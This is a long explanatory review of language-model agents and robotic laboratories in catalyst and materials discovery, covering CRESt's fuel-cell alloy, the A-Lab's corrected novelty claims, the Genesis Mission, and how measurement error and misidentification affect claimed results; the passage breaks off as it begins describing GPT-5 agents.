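# Language-model agents in materials and catalyst discovery: what they have achieved and how far they can be relied on

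## How catalysts and materials are discovered, and what a language-model agent does

Language-model agents are programs in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, does a task by running other software, reading the results and choosing the next step. Since 2023, chemists and materials scientists have built them to search databases, run simulations, plan syntheses and, in some laboratories, send instructions to robots. Extance's *AI agents accelerate catalyst discovery from simulation to scale-up* describes agents that finish in minutes work that used to take computational chemists days. That speed is easy to measure, but it is much harder to tell whether an experiment an agent recommends is worth running, which a laboratory has to judge before it commits money, materials or furnace time.

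### From an idea to a working material

A catalyst is a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction and is left unchanged by it. Iron catalysts help make the ammonia in fertiliser, and platinum speeds up the reactions in a hydrogen fuel cell. In announcements, "discovering" a catalyst or any other material can mean several things. A computer may have predicted that a crystal structure nobody has made would be stable, a chemist may have made a new material in the lab, or a known compound may have turned out to do a new job well.

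Discovery usually starts with an idea about which elements might work. Researchers turn it into candidates, meaning exact compositions and crystal structures, and use simulation to rule out most of them. Chemists then try to make the rest, which for many solids means mixing powders and baking them. They check what they have made and finally measure how well it performs. In Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, Patrick Sisson follows this sequence through the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that heats powders in crucibles, examines the products with X-rays and, for battery materials, measures how well they conduct ions. A fast simulation takes seconds per candidate, while a synthesis can take days and a proper durability test months, so a bad candidate wastes more time the later it is ruled out.

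Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard approximate method for the quantum mechanics of electrons in a material. A researcher supplies the positions of the atoms, and the calculation returns an energy. One part of that energy has no known exact formula, so every calculation approximates it, and different approximations give different answers. Most DFT calculations also describe a clean, regular crystal at absolute zero, which is very different from a catalyst in hot gas or acid.

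A machine-learned potential is a model trained on DFT results to estimate the same energies and forces thousands of times faster. Its estimates contain the errors of DFT as well as the model's own. The model's own errors tend to be largest for structures unlike those in the training data, but it still returns estimates for such structures.

For catalysts the number of interest is often the adsorption energy, the energy change when a molecule binds to a surface:

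E(adsorption) = E(surface with molecule) − E(bare surface) − E(free molecule)

A negative adsorption energy means that the molecule sticks to the surface. Good catalysts bind with moderate strength, because a molecule that binds too weakly leaves before it reacts and one that binds too strongly blocks the surface. Researchers therefore screen for candidates with adsorption energies near a target value. This takes relatively little computation but gives only a rough indication of activity. Errors of 0.1 or 0.2 electronvolts are common in DFT adsorption energies, and reaction rates are proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 50, and an error of 0.2 by a factor of more than 2,000. If ten candidates have adsorption energies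 within 0.1 electronvolts of each other, their ranking may mean very little.

X-ray diffraction (XRD) is the usual way to find out what a synthesis has produced. The instrument sends X-rays into a powder and records the angles at which they emerge strongly. These angles depend on the spacing between layers of atoms, so each crystalline phase (a region of the sample with one crystal structure) has a characteristic pattern of peaks. The pattern can still be misleading, because two compounds with the same arrangement of similar atoms can give nearly the same pattern, a larger peak can obscure those of a small impurity, and glassy material gives no sharp peaks. The A-Lab's first high-profile paper, which reported dozens of new materials in 2023, later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

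Bayesian optimisation is a statistical method for choosing the next experiment. It uses the results so far to predict a value for each untried recipe, together with an uncertainty, and weighs the two to decide which recipe to test. One common rule adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted value and picks the recipe with the highest total. With a multiple of one, a recipe predicted at 60 plus or minus 20 (total 80) goes ahead of one predicted at 70 plus or minus 2 (total 72), because the first might turn out much better than predicted. The method searches only the range of ingredients and temperatures it is given, and one mislabelled measurement can mislead it for many rounds.

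### The agent loop

All these tools predate language-model agents, which add a general-purpose coordinator that can read a request in ordinary English and combine the tools to carry it out. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the earlier practice of training a model on a fixed dataset for one task, such as predicting a property, with no feedback from later experiments. *Large language models in materials science and the need for open-source approaches* (Yang, Chen and Evans, 2026) describes the language model as the "brain" of such a system, which analyses the request, writes a plan and selects a tool. A separate evaluator may then assess the output.

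In a hypothetical example of this loop, a chemist types a request for a platinum-free nickel alloy that might catalyse the production of hydrogen from water.

1. The language model writes a plan and a database query for stable nickel alloys. The surrounding software runs the query and hands back 180 entries.
2. The model discards alloys with scarce or toxic elements, which leaves 60. It calls a machine-learned potential to estimate how strongly each one binds hydrogen, and nine come out close to platinum.
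3. It sends those nine for DFT calculations. Two crash. The model reads the error messages, changes a setting and runs them again. Four alloys still look good.
4. It picks one and writes a proposal: mix these powders, heat them at 900°C for twelve hours under argon, check the product by XRD, then measure how much hydrogen it produces in a test cell.
5. A chemist reads the proposal and agrees to it or refuses, which makes this an approval step. If the laboratory goes ahead, the results go back to the model. Suppose XRD shows that half the powder has turned into something else. The model might then suggest a lower temperature.

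Several things could have gone wrong here without showing in the proposal. The database might have held 400 matching alloys and returned only the first page. The agent might have used the potential on one face of each crystal when another face does most of the catalysis. The changed setting in the third step might have stopped the crash but made the answer worse. A chemist who reads only the final message sees one alloy and a plausible reason for it, so the record of the intermediate steps matters almost as much as the recommendation.

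The base model in this example is the language model itself, which takes in text and produces text. The scaffold is everything engineers have built around it: the prompts, the code that passes requests to tools, the memory of earlier steps and any automatic checks. QUASAR, a simulation system that Yang and colleagues review, has a scaffold with separate roles. A "Strategist" breaks the task into steps, an "Operator" prepares the input files for the simulation programs, and an "Evaluator" looks for problems in the finished work. Changing either the base model or the scaffold can make the agent behave quite differently, so a success rate applies only to the combination that was tested. Even for that combination the rate may vary, since, as Yang and colleagues point out, an agent can take a different path through the same question each time it runs.

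Credit for a result also has to be divided between the agent and the other tools it works with. Zheng and colleagues, as described by Yang and colleagues, used seven ChatGPT-based assistants alongside one human researcher to find good synthesis conditions for porous crystals. They coupled the assistants to Bayesian optimisation, which cut millions of possible conditions down to a manageable number. CRESt, an MIT system for finding fuel-cell catalysts, also combines language models with an optimiser. In such systems, the language model may set up the search and interpret the results while the optimiser picks the temperatures and proportions and a robot weighs and pours the ingredients. Any of the three could be mainly responsible for a good result. Measuring the language model's contribution requires running the same campaign without it.

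A "self-driving laboratory" does not necessarily use a language model either. In a report on a catalyst project at Argonne National Laboratory, Chemical Online (2026) describes such laboratories as using robotics, automation and AI to run experiments, analyse results and decide what to test next. Laboratories of this kind ran for years on optimisers alone.

### Levels of evidence

Because "discovery" covers so much, it helps to ask of every claimed material how far along the path it has got.

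| Level of evidence | What someone has done | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by a fast model | Run a machine-learned potential or a similar model on the candidate | The candidate may be unlike anything in the training data |
| Checked by DFT | Calculated its energy, and perhaps its adsorption energy, with approximate quantum mechanics | The approximation may fail, real surfaces differ from ideal ones, and there may be no way to make the material |
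| Made and identified | Produced a sample and matched its structure, usually by XRD | The match may be mistaken, or the material may be useless |
| Measured in use | Tested the sample at its intended job, such as running a reaction | The sample may be a lucky one, the comparison too kind or the test too short |
| Reproduced by others | Repeated the synthesis and the test in a separate laboratory | The material may still cost too much or wear out too soon |

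Projects do not always reach these levels in order. A catalyst can perform well in a test cell even though nobody is sure what it is, because surfaces often change once a reaction starts. People retelling a result can also place it at a higher level than it has reached. MOFGen, an agent system that Yang and colleagues review, proposed new porous crystals and filtered them by quantum-mechanical calculation, and chemists then synthesised five of them. Of the system's proposals, only those five have reached "made and identified", and synthesis alone does not show whether they are useful.

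The same care applies to a hit rate, the share of tested candidates that meet a stated criterion. Suppose a laboratory tests 50 of an agent's suggestions, makes the intended crystal in 20 cases and finds two that beat the existing catalyst. The agent's hit rate is 40 percent for making the material and 4 percent for improving on the existing catalyst. A reader who sees the 40 percent figure without its criterion could badly overestimate the agent. Judging the agent also requires a comparison with the hit rate a chemist or a simple optimisation algorithm would have achieved in 50 attempts.

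Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent gives each of a hundred proposals an 80 percent chance of success, about eighty succeed. A laboratory can benefit from an agent that is often wrong, provided that the agent has low confidence in the proposals likely to fail, because staff can then use the furnace for the more promising ones. Zhang and colleagues note that language models often still hallucinate (confidently invent things) and remain poorly calibrated even after they become proficient in a specialised field.

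### Three kinds of failure

When an agent predicts wrongly, the experiment exposes the mistake because the material does not form or does not work. Such failures are a normal part of research, and each one wastes a few days and some starting powder.

A wrong identification is more troublesome because the experiment appears to have succeeded. The analysis software or the agent misidentifies what the laboratory made, and the false result goes into the record. If an optimiser uses that record to choose the next experiment, the error affects later experiments too. Only rechecking the raw measurement or making a different kind of measurement is likely to catch the error.

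An unsafe action does harm whether or not the science was right. Yang and colleagues give the examples of a wrong reagent transfer and a mechanical collision, and observe that a physical laboratory has no "undo". Checks for unsafe actions therefore have to come before or during the action. They also warn against trusting the software's report of success, because a command to move liquid can return without an error while the vial is cracked or sitting crooked in its holder. They want cameras and sensors to confirm that the transfer took place.

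### Coscientist and ChemCrow

Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-4, was one of two systems from 2023 that set the pattern for later agents. It could search the internet and technical documentation, write and run code, and control laboratory equipment. Yang and colleagues report that it operated robotic liquid handlers and a heater-shaker to synthesise biphenyl and tolane, two simple organic compounds. Chemists had known both for more than a century, so the experiment showed that Coscientist could turn a written request into a physical product but did not test whether it could find anything new.

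In the same year, Bran, Cox and colleagues introduced ChemCrow, which gave GPT-4 eighteen chemistry tools. It planned syntheses of an insect repellent and three known organocatalysts (small organic molecules that act as catalysts), and a robotic platform carried them out. Human chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers to those of plain GPT-4, but GPT-4, when used as the judge, could not distinguish clearly wrong answers from ChemCrow's. A language model's approval was therefore weak evidence that an agent's chemistry was right, and developers who now rely on one model to check another have to show that their checker does better.

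Later systems controlled more equipment. ChemAgents, which Song and colleagues built on the open model Llama-3.1-70B, coordinates a mobile robot and a benchtop arm across 20 automated stations. Yang and colleagues report that its demonstrations included making six metal oxides, among them zinc oxide, another familiar material.

### The Genesis Mission

The US government is now funding this kind of work on a national scale. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order published in the Federal Register, President Trump directed the Department of Energy to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents. The order gave the energy secretary 240 days to review which federal laboratories had robotic facilities that AI could direct. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that the programme aims to double scientific productivity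 within a decade and that its head, Darío Gil, has had to rebut reports that his office is diverting research funds to the programme. The Department of Energy counted 297 projects in the first year in its October announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which included twelve larger awards worth $159 million in total. "Super Intelligence" is the department's current term for AI.

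Several of the projects concern catalysts. SLAC, a national laboratory in California, will lead one that connects AI reasoning directly with experiments on catalytic processes for energy and chemical production (SLAC, 2026). It also leads ISAAC (Integrated Scientific Agentic AI for Catalysis), which Stanford's *How SLAC is powering America’s AI science transformation* (2026) presents as a way to reason across X-ray data, neutron data, theory and published literature together. A team at Caltech plans a self-driving electrochemical laboratory to search more than 10 billion combinations of gases, electrolytes and operating conditions, beginning with catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into ethylene and ethanol. Caltech refers to "AI agents", but a machine-learning algorithm trained on the device's own data will choose each experiment and instruct the instrument, and this algorithm may or may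 not involve a language model.

The best-known Genesis laboratory studies microbes rather than materials. Energy Secretary Chris Wright commissioned the Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington state on 4 December 2025. *Department of Energy, PNNL Partner to Power the Nation's Bioeconomy* (Rickey) describes robotic arms that carry samples along a track between instruments, and plans for AI agents to analyse results as they arrive and redirect the next experiments, with automation engineers involved at all times. AMP2 is the prototype for a much larger facility, M2PC, which is planned to have more than 100 instruments and open by 2030. PNNL broke ground on M2PC in October 2026 (Stiffler, 2026, *New facility at Washington national lab will give researchers free access*).

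Press accounts have sometimes confused AMP2 with M2PC. Scientific American gave a price of $47 million for AMP2, the system that Wright opened, but Soufi (2025), in *Ginkgo Joins Genesis Project to Build a $47 Million Autonomous Robot Lab*, gives that as the price of M2PC. Ginkgo Bioworks, which built AMP2, put its price at $4.66 million in *Accelerating Microbial Research for the Bioeconomy* (2025). For materials, PNNL has a separate laboratory, MIRAL, with two AI-guided platforms that make and test electrolytes, the substances that carry charge inside a battery. Another PNNL laboratory links robots to agents that propose hypotheses and collect data on how to recover critical materials from raw feedstock.

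## CRESt and the robotic search for a fuel-cell catalyst

CRESt, short for Copilot for Real-world Experimental Scientists, is a robotic laboratory at MIT that makes and tests metal alloys as catalysts. In 2025 its builders reported in Nature that they had used it to find an eight-element alloy that gives far more fuel-cell power for its cost than palladium does. Coscientist and ChemCrow had made compounds that chemists already knew, whereas the CRESt team wanted a catalyst better than the existing ones and tested the alloy in a working fuel cell. It is less clear how much the language model contributed.

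In the first version, the language model was only an interface. The preprint *CRESt* (2023) describes how ChatGPT turned spoken commands into calls to Python routines, so chemists who could not program could use the robots. By 2025 the team was also using language models in the search itself.

### How CRESt chooses a recipe

There are about 888,000 ways to mix up to eight metals in steps of 5 percent, not counting differences in heating. Robots can make only a tiny fraction of these, so a search method has to choose which ones to try. In MIT News' *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments*, Ju Li, whose group built CRESt, criticises basic Bayesian optimisation for working in "a boxed-in design space". CRESt can include up to 20 precursor chemicals and substrates in a recipe, and it relies on the scientific literature to narrow this much larger space.

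*Accelerating multimetallic catalyst discovery with robotics and agentic AI* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more technical breakdown, though Peng is not fully independent, having written papers with one of CRESt's authors. Together, the two accounts describe the following division of work.

| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Interpret a request in ordinary English | Language model |
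| Find relevant literature and turn the text into numbers | Language model |
| Turn electron-microscope images into numbers | Vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) |
| Compress all these numbers into a smaller search space | Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method |
| Choose the next recipe | Bayesian optimiser |
| Give the go-ahead for new recipes | Researchers |
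| Mix, heat, image and test the samples | Robots and automated instruments |
| Add the results and the researchers' comments to the stored knowledge | Language model |
| Monitor the cameras and suggest what has gone wrong | Vision-language model |
| Decide which suggestions to adopt, and fix most of the faults | Researchers |

The optimiser therefore picks the recipes, and the language model influences the choice by shaping the space that the optimiser searches. The language model converts published text about a recipe's ingredients into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Two recipes are close together in this space if papers describe their ingredients in similar terms, even if nobody has made either one.

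An embedding has far too many dimensions for an optimiser that learns from a few hundred experiments, so CRESt uses principal component analysis to keep only the few directions in which the embeddings differ most. Li says that the reduced space "captures most of the performance variability", but ordinary principal component analysis takes no account of performance, so the directions it keeps are useful only if the literature describes good and bad catalysts differently. After each round, CRESt adds the new measurements and human comments to its stored knowledge and recalculates the reduced space, which can help correct a poor start.

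Within that space, the optimiser uses a rule known as the knowledge gradient:

value of testing recipe x = E(best predicted performance after testing x) − best predicted performance now

Here E is the average over the test's possible results. A recipe that is unlikely to be the best can still score well under this rule if its result would change the predictions for many other recipes. Peng and colleagues add that CRESt automatically adjusts the balance between trying unfamiliar recipes and refining good ones, while other systems often need a person to tune that balance.

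### Three months of fuel-cell tests

A direct formate fuel cell makes electricity from a dissolved formate salt. Peng and colleagues attribute more than half of the cell's energy losses to the reaction that removes electrons from the formate. Palladium, the conventional catalyst for this reaction, is expensive, and carbon monoxide and hydrogen atoms can stick to a catalyst's surface and block it.

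Over three months, CRESt's robots made materials with more than 900 chemistries and ran some 3,500 electrochemical tests. They made the materials by carbothermal shock, a very short burst of intense heat that forms tiny particles of many mixed metals. The best alloy contained palladium, platinum, copper, gold, iridium, cerium, niobium and chromium. Its power density per dollar was 9.3 times that of pure palladium.

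Power density is the power produced per unit area of electrode, and a catalyst can score well per dollar without a high power density. A 9.3-fold improvement over palladium could come from an alloy that matched its power density at about a ninth of the cost, or from one with half the power at about a nineteenth of the cost, though the second would need an electrode twice as large for the same output. The figure also depends on metal prices, so the alloy's advantage would shrink if palladium became cheaper.

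The test in a complete fuel cell removes some of this doubt. A screening test examines one small sample of catalyst, whereas a working cell also has a second electrode, a barrier between the electrodes and a flow of fuel, any of which can limit the output. In the complete cell, the alloy delivered a record power density for this type of device with a quarter of the precious metal used in earlier ones. MIT News gives no figure for how long the cell sustained that output, and a catalyst that degrades within days would be of little commercial use.

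Ren's doctoral thesis of May 2024, *Accelerating Novel Energy Catalyst Discovery Using Automation, Active Learning, and AI*, gives an earlier account of the same search. Ren reported an alloy of the same eight elements after 700 chemistries and 1,300 samples. Its performance for the cost was reportedly about ten times that of "commercial catalysts", whereas the later comparison was with pure palladium. Any language model that helped select those elements dates from spring 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable.

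The campaign identified a best catalyst, but neither MIT News nor Peng and colleagues say how many of the 900 chemistries beat palladium, so the campaign's hit rate is unknown.

### Samples that would not repeat

Early in the project, poor reproducibility limited the team's use of its optimiser. How a robot mixes and processes the ingredients can change an alloy's properties, and a badly placed sample can give a low reading that misleads the optimiser.

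The team pointed cameras at the equipment and connected them to a vision-language model that could also draw on the literature. The model could detect a millimetre-sized deviation in a sample's shape, or a pipette that had moved something out of place, and it suggested causes and fixes to the researchers by text and voice. People still did most of the debugging, but the researchers adopted some of the model's suggestions, and the results became more consistent, though MIT News does not report by how much.

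The review *Data-driven active learning approaches for accelerating materials discovery* (2026) overstates this part of the work when it credits CRESt's models with the ability to "autonomously diagnose and correct experimental anomalies". According to MIT, the models suggested explanations, and the researchers decided which to believe.

Cameras also miss anything that leaves no visible trace, such as slight contamination of a solution. *CatBot* (Freiesleben de Blasio, Kruger and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that coats a moving nickel wire with catalyst and tests up to 100 samples a day. The voltage at which the bare nickel oxidised suggested that traces of iron had contaminated the potassium hydroxide solution. Iron can considerably change how a nickel catalyst behaves.

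Machines like this one can repeat measurements quite closely. Catalysts are usually compared by their overpotential, the extra voltage above the theoretical minimum that a reaction needs to run at a given rate, so a lower value is better. Freiesleben de Blasio and colleagues report uncertainties of 4 to 13 millivolts for coatings that produce hydrogen. *AMPERE-2* (Fisker-Bødker, Persaud and colleagues, 2025) reports an uncertainty of 16 millivolts for a modified liquid-handling robot that tests catalysts for the oxygen-producing half of water splitting.

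Even errors of this size matter when a campaign keeps only its best result. If 900 identical catalysts were each measured with a random error whose standard deviation was 16 millivolts, the best would appear about 50 millivolts better than the average by luck alone. A team that reports the top reading from a large screen without repeating the measurement will usually overstate the material's performance. CRESt's fuel-cell test offers some protection against this because it was a new measurement of an alloy the team had already chosen.

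Some recorded results are off by much more than the typical error. Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, used four statistical checks to flag suspicious results among 125 experiments from an automated search for oxygen-producing catalysts. They then repeated seven flagged measurements and eight unflagged ones, having chosen both groups in advance. The unflagged results changed by 27 millivolts on average and the flagged ones by 76. Three of the flagged results changed by more than 130 millivolts, and these account for most of the gap, since the medians of the two groups were close. The team counted anything below 300 millivolts as a success and its best catalyst reached 242, so an error of 130 could easily turn a failure into an apparent record. Repeating the few most suspicious measurements would help guard against this with little extra work.

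All these figures measure how consistently one machine repeats its own results. If its reference electrode is wrong, the same error will recur in every test. Stanford (2026) reports that four independent laboratories got varying results when they tested catalysts for turning carbon dioxide into fuel. Smith and Dickinson (2022), in *Error, reproducibility and uncertainty in experiments for electrochemical energy technologies*, point out that electrochemists lack formal standard methods and that results for new materials are often hard to reproduce. A repeat by an outside laboratory is therefore especially valuable for a catalyst like CRESt's, but neither MIT News nor Peng and colleagues mention one. Going by their accounts, the alloy has reached "measured in use" but not "reproduced by others".

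### What the language model added

Li says that updating the search space with a language model gives "a big boost in active learning efficiency", but neither MIT News nor Peng and colleagues report a comparison with a campaign run without the language model.

*Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026) comes closer. It compares an ordinary optimiser with one whose starting search space a language model had narrowed. Both were used in a real attempt to make Rb₃BiI₆, a compound for which the authors found no earlier experimental report. Each version had one initial round and three rounds of optimisation. The version with the language model led throughout, but each version ran only once, and the authors accept that they cannot tell how much of the lead is ordinary variation between runs.

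Better evidence exists on whether a language model should choose the experiments itself, which CRESt leaves to an optimiser. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026) tested open-weight models on four existing datasets, where the model chose a candidate and was then given its recorded result. The models repeatedly beat random selection, even when the researchers hid the names of the features and the goal, so they evidently found some real signal. A standard Bayesian optimiser still did better on most of the tasks, so CRESt's use of an optimiser for this job seems sensible.

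CRESt's use of embeddings is more open to question. Feng and colleagues added ready-made numerical representations to the existing descriptors for each material in two datasets. One of these representations, Mat2Vec, comes from the text of scientific abstracts. The additions worsened the predictions in every case, reducing R² (a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average) by 11 to 18 percent on one dataset and 28 to 37 percent on the other. Letting GPT-5.2 choose among the available modelling strategies raised R² from 0.724 to 0.750 on the first dataset and lowered it from 0.704 to 0.684 on the second. CRESt's embeddings may do better, because the system revises them with its own results. But knowledge from the literature can evidently hurt a search as well as help it, so a laboratory would have to test whether it helps with its own problem.

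An optimiser can also do well without a language model. In their oxygen campaign, Feng and colleagues let a group of statistical models recommend 11 new recipes, and eight (73 percent) came in below 300 millivolts, compared with 18 of the first 125 experiments (14 percent). The models learned from those earlier experiments, so the contrast exaggerates their advantage over a competent rival method. Still, no such hit rate is available for CRESt.

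### A search for hydrogen catalysts in Taiwan and the United States

A platform from National Taiwan University, UCLA and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill ran on a similar scale. Research POP's *National Taiwan University, UCLA and UNC teams make autonomous catalyst discovery more interpretable* (2026) mentions no language model in the system. A statistical algorithm, a "locally quadratic bandit", selects the experiments, and Python code operates the pumps, valves and measuring equipment.

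The platform deposits catalysts from solution and measures how easily they produce hydrogen from water. It varies the concentrations of ten ingredients and the voltage and time used for the deposition. The team ran about 600 experiments to give the algorithm initial data, then five campaigns of 120 experiments each. In each campaign, they used 60 experiments to search broadly and 60 to refine the most promising area. In total, the platform tested about 1,200 recipes in 3,000 hours, which the team estimates would have taken at least 600 days by hand.

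The campaigns did not all arrive at the same recipe, so the researchers manually tested four of the best on a rotating electrode and measured platinum under the same conditions. Three of the deposits were rich in iron, cobalt and phosphorus, and the fourth in nickel, phosphorus and copper. One of the iron-cobalt recipes needed an overpotential of only 39 millivolts at 2 milliamps per square centimetre, and the nickel recipe needed 198 millivolts at 50 milliamps. These figures can't be compared directly, because a higher current always requires more voltage. The automated search minimised the overpotential at 50 milliamps, so someone designing a device for low currents might prefer a different recipe.

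The algorithm also gives a partial explanation of its choices. Near each good recipe, it approximates performance with a quadratic formula whose terms show how each ingredient matters and how pairs of ingredients interact. Anyone with the data can recalculate these terms, but they can't recalculate a reason written by a language model. With twelve variables, though, the formula has 91 coefficients, more than the 60 experiments of the refinement stage can determine alone, so some of the weaker interactions may not be real. Near the best iron-cobalt recipe, for instance, the formula gives magnesium almost no importance, which a chemist could check by leaving the magnesium out.

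## The A-Lab, from a corrected claim of new materials to experiments chosen by GPT-5

Researchers in the catalyst campaigns judged a sample mainly by how well it worked, but the argument over the A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in Berkeley, has been about what the robots made. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported 41 new compounds from 17 days of work. Outside chemists examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. In January 2026 the authors corrected the paper, whose title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel". By then the same group had built a second A-Lab inside a glovebox, where GPT-5 had chosen most of the experiments in a 53-day campaign.

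### The 2023 claim

The team began with the Materials Project, a public database of crystal structures computed by DFT. They selected structures that DFT predicted to be stable or very nearly stable and that were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of structures known from experiment. They then excluded materials that contained rare or toxic elements or were predicted to be unstable in air, which left 58 targets. For each target, robots mixed powders, heated them for four hours and took an eight-minute XRD scan of the product. If the target made up half of the product or less, software tried another recipe. By the original count, the laboratory made 41 of the 58 targets, or 71 percent.

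The A-Lab's language models of 2023 were small, specialised models trained on 33,343 published synthesis procedures, not chatbots. They represented each material as a list of numbers, found known materials similar to the target and reused their ingredients. One recipe for MgNi(PO₃)₄ was based on the one for BaMg₂(PO₄)₂, which chemists make from barium carbonate, magnesium oxide and an ammonium phosphate. The model replaced the barium carbonate with nickel oxide and kept the rest. In the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues credit recipes of this kind with 30 of the 36 successes. When such recipes failed, a planning algorithm without a language model chose the next attempt using computed reaction energies and earlier results. The language models did not identify the products, which was the step where the problems arose.

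### How the software identified the products

A neural network made the first identification. For each target, the team trained a network on simulated XRD patterns of the target and of known compounds that share its elements. They simulated 200 patterns per compound, with random distortions and stray peaks, so that the network could handle imperfect samples. To analyse a real pattern, the software ran 100 versions of the network, each with half of certain connections switched off at random. It took the most common answer and used the share of versions that gave it as the confidence. But if the true product was missing from the training patterns, all 100 versions could give the same wrong answer.

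The software had no measured patterns for the targets, so it used patterns calculated from the DFT structures. The volumes of these structures are on average about 4 percent too large, which shifts the peaks. A peak at 60 degrees moves by almost a full degree, enough to confuse one compound with another. Another set of neural networks corrected the volumes, reducing the average error to 1.8 percent.

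Rietveld refinement then checked the network's answer. This method calculates the whole pattern that a proposed mixture should give, then adjusts the atomic spacings, particle sizes and proportions until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Normally a crystallographer decides what to adjust and when to give up on a structure. At the A-Lab, a program trained by reinforcement learning decided what to adjust and was rewarded for reducing the mismatch. According to the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. This was little preparation for the A-Lab's targets, which span 33 elements.

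### Why a known material can look new

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the original 41 products and two more that had needed human help. They concluded that the A-Lab had misidentified the large majority and that the rest were already known. In some cases, a known compound or a mixture of known compounds matched the pattern better than the target did. Their most far-reaching objection was that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. In a disordered crystal, two elements share the same set of positions at random. Many real crystals are disordered, but the Materials Project contains only structures in which every position belongs to one element.

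The target Ba₂ZrSnO₆ shows how an automated fit can go wrong in this way. In the computed structure, zirconium and tin alternate like the squares of a three-dimensional chessboard. Chemists had reported a compound of the same composition in 1996, as Szymanski and colleagues note in the corrected supplement, but with zirconium and tin scattered at random over those positions. The atoms sit in almost the same places either way, so nearly all the XRD peaks coincide. Regular alternation adds only a few weak peaks, whose height depends on how differently the two metals scatter X-rays. A zirconium ion has 36 electrons and a tin ion 46, and a rough calculation puts the strongest extra peak at under 1 percent of the height of the main one. Noise in an eight-minute scan could easily hide it.

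Software that fits the regular structure to a disordered sample will therefore get a good match and report that the target was made. The A-Lab's records list Ba₂ZrSnO₆ as the product of a reaction between 800 and 900°C. Measuring the sample's composition would not reveal the mistake, because the regular and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same proportions.

Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material should first try to explain the diffraction pattern with known materials, including leftover ingredients and likely by-products. They say researchers should choose a simpler, more symmetrical structure if it fits about as well as the proposed one. They also consider automated Rietveld refinement not yet reliable.

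Misidentifying a compound can also affect later experiments. The A-Lab's planner kept a list of the reactions it had observed, 88 by the end, and skipped recipes that led to intermediates it had already seen. This reduced the number of recipes to test by up to 80 percent for some targets, but one misidentified intermediate in the list could make the planner skip a recipe that would have worked.

### What the correction changed

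| | Original paper, 2023 | Corrected paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made by the laboratory | 41 (71 percent) | 36 (63 percent) |
| Inconclusive from XRD | None | 4 |
| Claim of novelty | New materials | Materials new to the prediction platform |

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues replied that they had meant the materials were new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had also reanalysed the XRD patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked their work. The new analysis supported the platform's conclusion in 36 of 40 cases and was inconclusive in the other four. They dropped one further compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had included it in the training data by mistake.

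The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. A disordered sample of Ba₂ZrSnO₆ is a success under that rule, whereas Leeman and colleagues would call it a misidentified known material. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as the target and partly about the data. Szymanski and colleagues maintain that each of the 36 patterns fits satisfactorily only with the target included, though they accept that many of the samples also contain prominent by-products.

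The 63 percent is the A-Lab's success rate at making requested compounds, with the products identified by XRD alone. That rate is high enough to be useful to a chemist who wants to make a predicted oxide, but it doesn't measure how often the A-Lab discovers new materials. The corrected supplement cites earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. Readers can still find the old claim on PubMed Central, where the summary line above the corrected article includes the phrase "41 novel compounds".

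### A second laboratory, with GPT-5 choosing the samples

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, told Scientific American that his group wants better materials but is also asking, "Can you build an AI that acts like a scientist?" *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build one. The robots work in a nitrogen-filled glovebox because the target materials can react with traces of water.

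These materials are lithium halide spinels, candidates for the solid electrolyte of a future battery. In their crystal structure, called spinel, chloride ions form a framework, and lithium and other metal ions occupy gaps in it. The lithium ions carry current by hopping into empty gaps, which a chemist can create by changing the other metals. For instance, Li₂MnCl₄ contains manganese ions with a charge of +2. If scandium ions with a charge of +3 replace half of them, the charges balance only with a quarter less lithium, which gives Li₁.₅Mn₀.₅Sc₀.₅Cl₄.

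To measure how well a sample conducts, the team pressed the powder into a pellet and applied an alternating voltage at many frequencies. Software fitted the response to a simple electrical circuit to find the pellet's resistance R, and then calculated

conductivity = thickness / (R × area)

Battery developers generally want a solid electrolyte to reach about 1 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm) or more.

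The campaign ran from 3 November to 26 December 2025 and produced 352 samples. People designed the first 77, to test the equipment and give the agents some data, and submitted another 12 by hand during the campaign. GPT-5 agents proposed the remaining 263. Robots weighed, mixed, heated and ground the powders, while people sealed the XRD samples under film and did some of the other measurement steps.

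Fei and colleagues used three agents, all built on GPT-5 but with different prompts.

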